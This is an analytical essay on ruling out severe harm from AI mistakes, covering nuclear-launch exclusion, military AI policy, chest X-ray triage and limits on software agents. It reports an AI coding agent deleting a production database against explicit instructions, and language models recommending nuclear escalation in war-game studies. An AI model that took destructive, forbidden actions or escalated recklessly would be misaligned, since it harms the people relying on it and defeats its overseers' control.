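# Ruling out severe harm from AI mistakes in high-stakes use

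## What an AI mistake is and what ruling out severe harm requires

Artificial intelligence systems already drive cars, cool data centres and edit company databases, and in time they may run power grids. All of them make errors. Most of these errors do little harm, and newer systems generally make fewer. But where a single error could do far more damage than an ordinary accident, making fewer errors is not much reassurance. Operators, regulators and the public want to know what would justify confidence that the disastrous error will not happen. Engineers call this confidence assurance when it rests on evidence and argument and applies to a stated use, such as a particular system driving on particular roads in particular weather.

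The problem belongs to both AI safety and safety engineering. AI safety research has concentrated on people who use AI to do harm and on systems that pursue goals their makers never wanted. Safety engineering developed around aircraft, reactors and chemical plants, where accidents happen even though nobody wants them. AI mistakes are accidents of this kind, but they involve a new kind of machine.

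### Mistakes, misuse and misalignment

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) count a harmful output as a mistake if the AI system did not know it would cause harm that the developer did not intend. The user must not have wanted the harm either, and the harm must follow from a fairly short series of outputs. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut.

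Changing one fact in that story would make it a different problem. If a saboteur tells the agent to burn out the line, this is misuse. If the agent knows that the line will fail and loads it anyway, against its developer's intent, this is misalignment. If dozens of companies each hand a little more of the grid to software over several years, until the whole network is fragile, Shah and colleagues would call that a structural risk, a harm that no change to a single person or system would have prevented.

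A system "knows", in the broad sense used here, whatever someone could in principle predict from the system itself or its training. So a model that praises an argument more when the user has said he likes it counts as misaligned, even if it isn't plotting anything, because the bias is in the model. A joke about death, told to a user who happens to be at a funeral, counts as a mistake if nobody told the system about the funeral. Real cases can be hard to classify this way. An assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the incident among recent failures of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. The assistant had the instruction, so ignorance explains the deletion poorly, but a blunder explains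 it at least as well as a hidden purpose does. A mechanism that blocks deletions works in either case.

Missing information is the most common factor in Shah and colleagues' examples. Doctors and nurses often pass on important facts aloud, so a system that reads only the digital record will make decisions without those facts. Information can also go missing within an AI system that splits a large task into nested smaller ones. The part that solves a small problem may lack the goals and constraints of the whole task, and the part that combines the answers may lack information about how uncertain they are. Shah and colleagues compare this with the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which upper management did not take engineers' concerns seriously enough.

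### Counting severe harms

Shah and colleagues reserve "severe harm" for incidents that significantly harm humanity. For a single industry a lower bar is more useful: harm far beyond the accidents that the industry already lives with, such as a blackout across a region where the ordinary accident is one dead line. With either bar, the expected number of severe harms in a year is a product of three quantities:

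yearly severe harms = N × p × q

N is the number of actions the AI takes in situations where severe harm is possible, p is the chance that any one of them is a dangerous mistake, and q is the chance that nothing stops a dangerous mistake before it does its damage. If the AI takes a million such actions a year, with p at 1 in 10,000 and q at 1 in 100, it makes on average 100 dangerous mistakes, of which the safeguards stop 99 and miss one.

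| Case | N | p | q | Severe harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| People take back nine in ten of the risky actions | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| A check that misses only 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| A small first stage, with p far worse than hoped | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| A model ten times better, used ten times as much | 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 |

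Shah and colleagues name three ways to get further assurance besides making systems more capable. The first is to keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, which lowers N. The second is to pass each action through a shield, a mechanism that verifies the action is safe before the system carries it out, which lowers q. The third is to deploy in stages, from low stakes to high, finding and fixing problems along the way. Staging keeps N small while p is still unknown, so that unexpected problems do little harm, but it does not lower the product by itself.

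The operator has to estimate p, which changes with conditions. Returning actions to people reduces the harm that AI causes but adds any harm the people cause. The value of q depends on how well the safeguards perform on the mistakes this system actually makes, which may be the ones their designers did not anticipate.

### How likely is severe harm from a mistake?

Shah and colleagues think severe harm from AI mistakes is unlikely, and after setting out the approaches above they set mistakes aside to focus on misuse and misalignment. They argue that where someone might attack on purpose, the defences already have to withstand a determined adversary, so they should also withstand a mistake. Where accidents are the main worry, as in heavy industry, safety engineering already makes severe harm from human error extremely rare, and they argue it should do the same for AI error "as long as we continue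 to apply these" precautions. They think the argument is weakest for research that might produce a dangerous technology and for military use.

This is a good argument for expecting severe harm to be rare, but a weaker one for ruling it out. Defences against attackers are mostly designed to keep outsiders out, whereas an agent with authority to issue commands is already inside them. The comparison with human error also depends on the very high bar for severe harm, as Shah and colleagues partly concede. If the bar were lowered to include the loss of a spacecraft, their own example, Challenger, would meet it, and that happened at an organisation with plenty of safety engineers. The argument also requires operators to keep applying the old precautions to a system they bought to work faster, and whether they will is a prediction about people and budgets.

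Two differences between AI models and human staff weaken the argument further. The first is that copies of one model can make the same error at the same moment. Unlike a thousand grid operators, a thousand copies of one model share the same blind spots. Errors may coincide even between different models, since there is evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models get larger. In the worked case, there may still be a hundred dangerous mistakes a year, but many could happen at once. A network can usually withstand the loss of one line, and repair crews can deal with two or three, but if all hundred mistakes happen in one afternoon, the q of 1 in 100 that engineers estimated from single failures no longer applies. Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction fixes every copy, which has not been possible with human staff.

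Speed is the other difference. Many ordinary precautions depend on a person noticing something odd and stopping it. A system that issues one command a second issues sixty while an operator spends a minute on the first alarm. Shah and colleagues themselves expect human supervision of very capable systems to be difficult, especially "at machine scale and speed", and they would not rely purely on human overseers for such systems. But this objection applies only where the safeguard is a person. A protective relay cuts off an overloaded line in a fraction of a second, whatever caused the overload. So the optimistic argument is strongest in industries with fast automatic protection that treats every command alike, and weakest where safety has always depended on attentive staff.

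### Why a more capable system is not yet an assured one

Mistakes come from missing ability or missing information, so greater capability lowers p, and Shah and colleagues call it a major component of the remedy. But it is not enough on its own. People give a better system more to do, as the last row of the table shows. A better system can also still lack information, such as something a nurse said in the corridor that was never entered in the medical record, although it might think to ask. And capability is usually measured by the average rate of success, which is a poor guide to the worst failures.

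Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure that last gap. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant problems that call for web browsing and file handling, and on 26 simulated airline customer service cases. Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The group also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked each model how sure it was of its work. From the results they computed twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

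One of the twelve measures is outcome consistency, which equals (2s − 1)² for a task on which an agent succeeds in a share s of its attempts. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, because in both cases users know what to expect. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public scoreboard, average outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, so even the most consistent agent gets different results on repeated attempts at some tasks.

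Reliability on the scoreboard improves more slowly than accuracy. Overall, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while the combined reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent fails about a quarter as often as the least accurate one, but its reliability score falls short of a perfect 1 by about half as much (0.15 against 0.31). On the open-ended assistant tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

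The safety measures matter more for severe harm, and Rabanser and colleagues keep them out of the combined score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. Two agents on the scoreboard have nearly the same accuracy, 79% and 80%, but very different safety results. One broke a safety rule, for instance by refunding the wrong amount, in about 6% of tasks, and its violations had an average severity of 0.53 on a scale where 1 is the worst. The other broke a rule in about 1% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.12.

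These tests are small. They cover two kinds of task, with one software setup for each, and another language model judged the violations. Each model had 955 plain repeated runs, so a dangerous mistake with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per run would have less than a one in ten chance of appearing even once. The study can show that failure patterns do not always follow success rates, but it cannot be used to estimate p in the worked case.

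In *New Paper*, a summary of their own work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They put the threshold for unsupervised high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%, and doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. They acknowledge that extending the present trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. Even at 99.999% accuracy, an agent would make ten errors in a million actions, so a good deal would still depend on safeguards, though some of those errors might not be dangerous. By comparison, aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

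How the remaining errors behave matters as much as how many there are. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. They split each model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but, in a noisy trend, less consistent errors on the hardest. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their summary, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French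 poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, pointed out that a model with tiny errors, nearly all of them variance, would rate as highly incoherent by the paper's measure. The researchers responded by revising their summary to stress that they measure the make-up of errors, not their number. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the central result could reflect the questions rather than the models, because a long chain of reasoning can make more of the wrong answers look plausible than a short one can. That seems a fair doubt about the cause. The correlation stands, although the models date from 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them.

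A biased error is easy to find, since one trial in the right situation exposes it, but every copy of the system will make the same error in that situation. An error of variance affects only some copies, so a successful trial can miss it. Averaging repeated answers reduces variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias did not change. They add that this is impractical for actions in the world, where the system can rarely return to the starting state and try again.

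## Keeping AI out of extreme-stakes decisions

The surest way to prevent a disastrous AI mistake is to keep the system out of the decision. This reduces N, the number of risky actions, to zero, no matter how error-prone the model is or how often the safeguards fail. Checking and testing always leave some chance of failure that somebody has to estimate, but an operator who reserves a decision for people doesn't need to know how often the AI would get it wrong.

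A rule that reserves a decision for humans has to define the decision precisely enough for an engineer to tell which functions it covers. The software must also have no means of carrying out the decision, such as launch codes, credentials or a wired connection to the switch. Someone outside the organisation should be able to confirm this, which is usually the hardest part. For example, satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but they don't show what software runs in a command bunker.

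Keeping AI out of a decision leaves it open to people's own errors and gives up whatever good the AI would have done. Exclusion therefore suits decisions that come up rarely, leave some time for thought and allow no second try. It is a poor fit for decisions that come up thousands of times a day or must be made within seconds.

### Nuclear launch

The decision to use a nuclear weapon fits that description better than any other, and governments have gone furthest in reserving it for humans. The severe harm to rule out is any nuclear strike that a properly informed government would not have ordered. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that a decision to use nuclear weapons must require human action, as Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) reported. Congress put the same idea into the US defence act for fiscal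 year 2025. Section 1638, which the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes, is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition, that AI must not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when a president orders nuclear use.

A prohibition was still pending in the autumn of 2026. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next defence act that would forbid AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A Senate vote to open debate failed in July for reasons that had little to do with AI, and the House passed its own version of the act the following week, on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to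 Senate*. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put AI guardrails in the bill.

The UN General Assembly first took up the subject in December 2025, when it demanded in resolution 80/23 that states keep human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that contain AI. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear weapons state voted in favour.

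Yet the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all said in some form that people would stay in control of the decision, as had China, India and Pakistan. The opponents seem to dislike having the rule imposed on them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that the American delegation, in opposing a companion resolution on military AI, warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control".

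Little changed in 2026. India told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*. In November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and the main points reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) include no pledge about AI. In December the 75 members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to ensure human control, but all nine powers boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

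Most nuclear powers accept the principle, but outsiders cannot verify that they follow it. Leaders' own interests make this less alarming, because a president who let software launch weapons without human approval would give up the most important power of the office.

### What human control leaves open

Nearly all these commitments concern the last step. Section 1638 still allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, as noted in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision. The Senate draft leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that one senator had proposed separately.

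Suppose software analyzes satellite and radar data, reports that an attack is under way and ranks the possible responses, and a president then has ten minutes to choose. The president still decides whether to launch, but is now also the safeguard against the AI's mistakes. The main danger is a false warning from the AI, and q is the chance that the president believes it. N is no longer zero, because it counts every warning and list of options the AI supplies.

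That q could be high. Ten minutes leaves little time to question a machine's warning, and people tend to defer to automated advice even when they have longer, as doctors sometimes do. If every sensor feeds the same software, the president also has no independent evidence to check the warning against. A more useful exclusion would keep at least one source of evidence free of AI, so that a false warning would look confirmed only if two independent systems failed.

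Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that militaries already use such systems to advise human strategists. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, similarly argues that AI's main effect is on how people come to think about escalation. The quality of the advice therefore matters, and several experiments offer evidence about it.

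*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early study in which five language models played through a simulated 14-day crisis by choosing from 27 set actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

Payne (2026) built a more detailed game in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 actions, described only in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of games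 in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strike | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. The 95% figure often quoted in the press is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals such as alerts and threats, not the rate of nuclear use.

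The game also included accidents, in which the simulator, with a small probability, replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one. Only the side that suffered the accident knew. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from such accidents. In one of them, it had chosen a nuclear campaign that it described as controlled and limited to military targets, and the simulator turned this into full strategic war. The choice was already extreme, so a small escalation was enough to cause all-out war. A state that keeps its forces far below that level has more room for error.

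Payne's models also misjudged each other. In one game, Claude was close to total victory and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat from GPT-5.2 as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. A president who relied on Claude's assessment would have been overconfident just before that threat.

Twenty-one games in which models acted as leaders and tried to win are thin evidence about how models would advise a real government. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of written scenarios instead of games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences about threats to the state's survival, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options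 in random order, giving about 380,000 answers in all.

In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of answers. Every model recommended actual use in less than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The average rate was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. The inconsistency between runs is harder to excuse. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

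The study used multiple-choice questions with no agreed right answer and did not compare the models with human experts, but Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier war game between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Their own result suggests an easy precaution: a staff officer can put the same question to the model fifty times and see how much the answers vary. That would not correct a bias common to every run, such as a model being readier to threaten on behalf of one country than another.

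### Weapons below the nuclear threshold

For other weapons, severe harm means an outcome such as an attack that kills large numbers of civilians or starts a war that neither side chose. Efforts to keep AI out of decisions about these weapons have made much less progress. The usual American definition of an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The United States does not ban such weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a review of new systems. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means either. Without clear definitions, nobody can specify which decisions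 to reserve for humans.

The Senate draft would fill some of these gaps. It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down, and that the department record failures and near misses, the kind of data needed to estimate p. But the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the testing office that would check the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

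A supplier can also refuse to take part, as Anthropic did in 2026 while negotiating a $200 million contract with the Defense Department. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that AI models are not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not constrain military action. In court, the government added that Anthropic's restrictions could disable military systems during an operation, as The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reported.

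In March the department used two separate statutes to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, permanently blocked one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In late September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

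Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). One designation is blocked and the other stands. Two days later, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the department was not using Claude for war activities. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, in addition to the two uses in the court case.

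Anthropic's refusal lowers N only for Claude, since the department can buy from other companies, as Lin observed. The department was also slow to stop using Claude. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites reports that the military was still using it to support bombing in Iran after the dispute began. That use may not have crossed either of Anthropic's lines, since planning support is not an autonomous weapon, but a supplier has few ways to check.

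There is a serious case for military use. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* gives two examples from Michael. He told a Senate hearing in May that a space-based interceptor might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it releases decoys, and he wanted autonomous systems to find mines in the Strait of Hormuz. In both cases the target is a machine, and waiting for a person to decide could lead to more deaths than an occasional wrong shot. The government's worry about refusals is also reasonable, because a model that stops working in the middle of a battle can get people killed. The argument for keeping AI out is much stronger when the targets are people and a commander has minutes to look.

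### Whether competition defeats bans

People often argue that no ban on military AI can last, since whoever holds back will lose to a rival who does not. Military spending plans support this argument. The Pentagon asked Congress to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year. Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the May hearing, said the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate". Michael agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries could do.

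But the same governments also compete in nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have still committed themselves to human control over their use. The difference is probably how much harm a delay does. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike loses little by giving its president time to think, and it loses almost everything if software launches by mistake. In missile defence, an interceptor that waits for permission misses its target. If this is right, bans should hold for launch decisions and fail for missile defence, with hard cases in between, such as drones that hunt soldiers where the enemy is jamming the radio link to their operators. Even the prediction that bans will hold for launch decisions is uncertain, because the nuclear pledges have not yet been tested by a crisis in which one side believed that speed would save it.

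### Research that turns out to be dangerous

Lawmakers can name nuclear launch because everybody already knows that it is dangerous. Research has no comparable list of known dangers, though it is one of the two areas, along with military use, where Shah and colleagues rely least on ordinary precautions. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life, bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known organisms use. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by their shape, and so do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. Mirror bacteria might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. The group, some of whose members had earlier worked towards making such an organism, thought that the first one was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody make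 one.

An AI system that plans experiments could take the same path without any bad intent. Mirror-image proteins make attractive drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A system asked to make them cheaply might sensibly propose building a mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, and later a cell to hold it. If neither the system nor anyone on the project knows where this leads, the result is a mistake. A list of forbidden experiments from 2020 would probably not have included building such a cell.

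Exclusion in research therefore has to work proposal by proposal, before a laboratory carries anything out. Reviewers can judge a product by its properties instead of its name, asking whether it could copy itself, spread outside the laboratory or escape the defences that normally contain such things, and whether anyone could recall it. If an answer is worrying, the proposal goes to people with the authority to refuse it. The laboratory enforces a refusal by not letting the AI order DNA or run the robots itself.

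Human review need not take much staff time. If an AI system proposes 10,000 experiments a year and one in fifty raises concern, people would need to do 200 full reviews. At a day each, these would take about one person's working year. Most experiments can wait a day, so research is far better suited to human approval than missile defence is.

However, reviewers can miss dangers that their field has not yet recognised. A careful biologist in 2015 might well have approved the mirror ribosome. Reviewers who assess one step at a time can also miss a danger that is clear only from the whole programme, so they need to see where a line of work is going. Review stops only the dangerous experiments that somebody recognises, so it reduces N but not to zero.

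### Civil law and company terms

Most civil rules on high-stakes AI try to reduce the risk of severe harm, not eliminate it. The European Union's AI Act bans a short list of uses outright, including social scoring and predicting from a personality profile alone that a person will commit a crime. These bans, which have applied since February 2025, protect people's rights, and none of them exists because a single error could be catastrophic. Software that helps control the electricity supply falls into the Act's high-risk class, where use is legal under conditions such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Under the Act as passed, most of these duties would start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as power supply, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI inside products with their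 own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Act does not cover military uses.

AI companies put similar conditions in their terms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 bar customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including critical infrastructure, medicine, credit and law enforcement. A company can see the requests that reach its model, but usually not what the customer does with the answers, and its main penalty is closing the account. Such terms mostly restrain customers who would have been careful anyway. When customers comply, the AI still drafts the decision and the reviewer is a safeguard, as in the nuclear case.

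Even a flat prohibition can become a default that officials may override, with or without pressure from a foreign rival. In the autumn of 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive to let its chief AI officer waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses", according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The directive still forbids staff to rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches or the denial of benefits. A waiver cannot override the law or government-wide policy, and the officer must record the technical and operational reasons for it, so an auditor could at least count how often the department grants one.

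## Limiting the damage a deployed system can do

Hospitals and software companies make too many small decisions for people to keep AI out of all of them. They can instead let the system act but limit the harm any one action could do. An action that cannot cause severe harm no longer counts toward N, the number of risky actions, even if the system keeps making mistakes at the same rate.

### Low-stakes settings

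Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an ideal version of such limits in *Low stakes alignment*. He defines a situation as low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The AI must also be unable to corrupt its own training quickly or to seize resources from people. If these conditions hold, the developer does not need to foresee every difficult case. The system may behave badly for a while when circumstances change, but retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

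Christiano also gives a formal version. Suppose the system makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the final outcome, provided the system behaves well afterwards, and let k be the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from an earlier one. His goal is that the total loss, compared with a system that always does what its operators would want, should be at most about

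ρ × k × √T

If at most ρ is at stake in each of T decisions, the total loss cannot exceed ρ × T. The guarantee is therefore useful only if k, the number of decisions the system takes to learn from its errors, is much smaller than √T. Suppose a system makes a million decisions with at most $100 at stake in each, so it can lose at most $100 million. If it learns from its errors after 10 decisions, the guarantee limits the loss to about $1 million, ignoring a constant factor. If it learns after 1,000 decisions, the limit is $100 million, the same as with no guarantee. The mathematics is rigorous only for simple learning problems, but Christiano argues less formally that neural networks should behave similarly.

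He devised the setting to isolate the research problem of finding a good training objective, not to advise operators. But operators can influence ρ and k by limiting what one action can do and by finding errors sooner. His condition about corrupted training also has a practical counterpart, which is that a mistake must not destroy the means of correcting it, such as logs and backups.

### Operating domains and safe stops

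An operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system may act. For a driverless car, these include road types, speeds and weather. A low speed limit reduces ρ directly, since a crash at 30 kilometres an hour is far less likely to kill than one at 100.

Engineers write the limits in terms the system can measure, such as its position on a map or how far its cameras can see. The system compares these readings with the limits as it runs, and when it is about to cross one, it stops safely, for instance by pulling over. Recognising a problem and stopping both take time. A car travelling at 30 metres a second that takes two seconds to recognise fog and then brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, covers 60 metres before braking and 150 while braking, so it drives 210 metres in conditions it was not meant to drive in. At half the speed, the distance is 68 metres. The limits need a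 margin at least that wide, or the car has to slow down as visibility falls.

Limiting a system to a defined operating domain works best for conditions that somebody thought to list. An odd arrangement of traffic cones, for example, may not violate any listed limit. Software can also compare each new input with the training data and flag whatever looks unfamiliar, but a dangerous situation can look ordinary. Companies and regulators can shrink the domain after a problem occurs, as they have with Waymo's driverless cars on freeways, but this doesn't prevent the first problem.

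Stopping also has to be safe. A parked car is usually safe, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so something else has to take over the controls.

### Passing uncertain cases to people

Where cases arrive one at a time, a system can handle those it classifies with high confidence and pass the rest to people. Chest X-rays suit this approach because many are normal and radiologists are scarce. The software scores each image for signs of disease. It automatically reports images that score below a strict threshold as normal, and a radiologist reads the others. Oxipit, whose ChestLink software works this way, expects it to handle 15% to 40% of daily reporting. ChestLink was the first such product to gain European approval, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). British law still requires a person to sign every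 report.

A hospital network that takes a million chest X-rays a year and automates 40% of them has 400,000 automated cases. If the software misses something in one case in 10,000, 40 patients a year receive a false all-clear.

Published miss rates are higher than that. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies. The table uses the counts from four of them to show how many misses each rate would produce in 400,000 automated cases.

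| Study | Abnormal X-rays caught | Misses per 10,000 called normal | Misses in 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, preventive checks | 99.9% | 9 | about 370 |
| United Arab Emirates, visa applicants | 96.2% | 8 | about 320 |
| India, several sites | 66.7% | 10 | about 400 |
| South Korea, health screening | 97.2% | 71 | about 2,850 |

The Indian system overlooked a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet its miss rate per normal report was close to Moscow's, because only 3 X-rays in 1,000 showed anything abnormal. If it had called every X-ray normal, it would have missed only 30 in 10,000. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes emergency department software that found three of the four collapsed lungs among 346 X-rays. Its all-clears for collapsed lungs were right 99.7% of the time, mainly because the condition was rare. They would be wrong much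 more often in a trauma unit, where collapsed lungs are more common. A hospital therefore needs to know how common disease is among its own patients before it can use a miss rate measured elsewhere.

The Moscow figures need some caution. Vasilev led both that study and the review. The study's counts also show 45% of X-rays as abnormal and no false alarms, although the usual share in the review is 1% to 20%. Perhaps every image sent to a radiologist was counted as abnormal. In that case 99.9% is too high, but the count of 290 misses would still be correct.

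Many of the findings that AI tools miss on chest X-rays are minor, and radiologists miss things too. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* describes a study in which a commercial tool made no more critical misses than radiologists did. Scattered misses are expected, but severe harm would come from a shared failure, such as a software update that makes the tool call one kind of early tumour normal in every hospital that uses it. Hospitals might not notice for months, because no radiologist looks at the images that the software clears.

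Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random selection of the automatic normals. If they re-read 5% of the 400,000, they would find about 18 misses a year at Moscow's miss rate. If an update made the software ten times worse, they would find three or four a week, and the hospital would probably notice within a few weeks. In one month at the worse rate, about 300 patients would receive a false all-clear, compared with the usual 30. Re-reading a sample is much less likely to catch a narrow failure. If the software began to miss a rare type of tumour in 40 patients a year, the re-readers would find about two of them, too few to stand out.

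A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but leaves more cases for people to review. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software tuned for automatic reporting caught over 99% of abnormal images but cleared only 28% to 67% of normal ones. No threshold helps when the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence or lacks relevant information. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a further scan even if the X-ray is normal, and the software may not have access to the notes that mention the smoking.

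### Permissions and undo for software agents

A software agent's domain is whatever its credentials let it reach. Severe harm here means the permanent loss of data that many people depend on. An operator can give the agent a credential that works only on a test copy of the system, make the agent's actions reversible, delay deletions so that someone can cancel them, and keep backups that the agent's credentials cannot reach.

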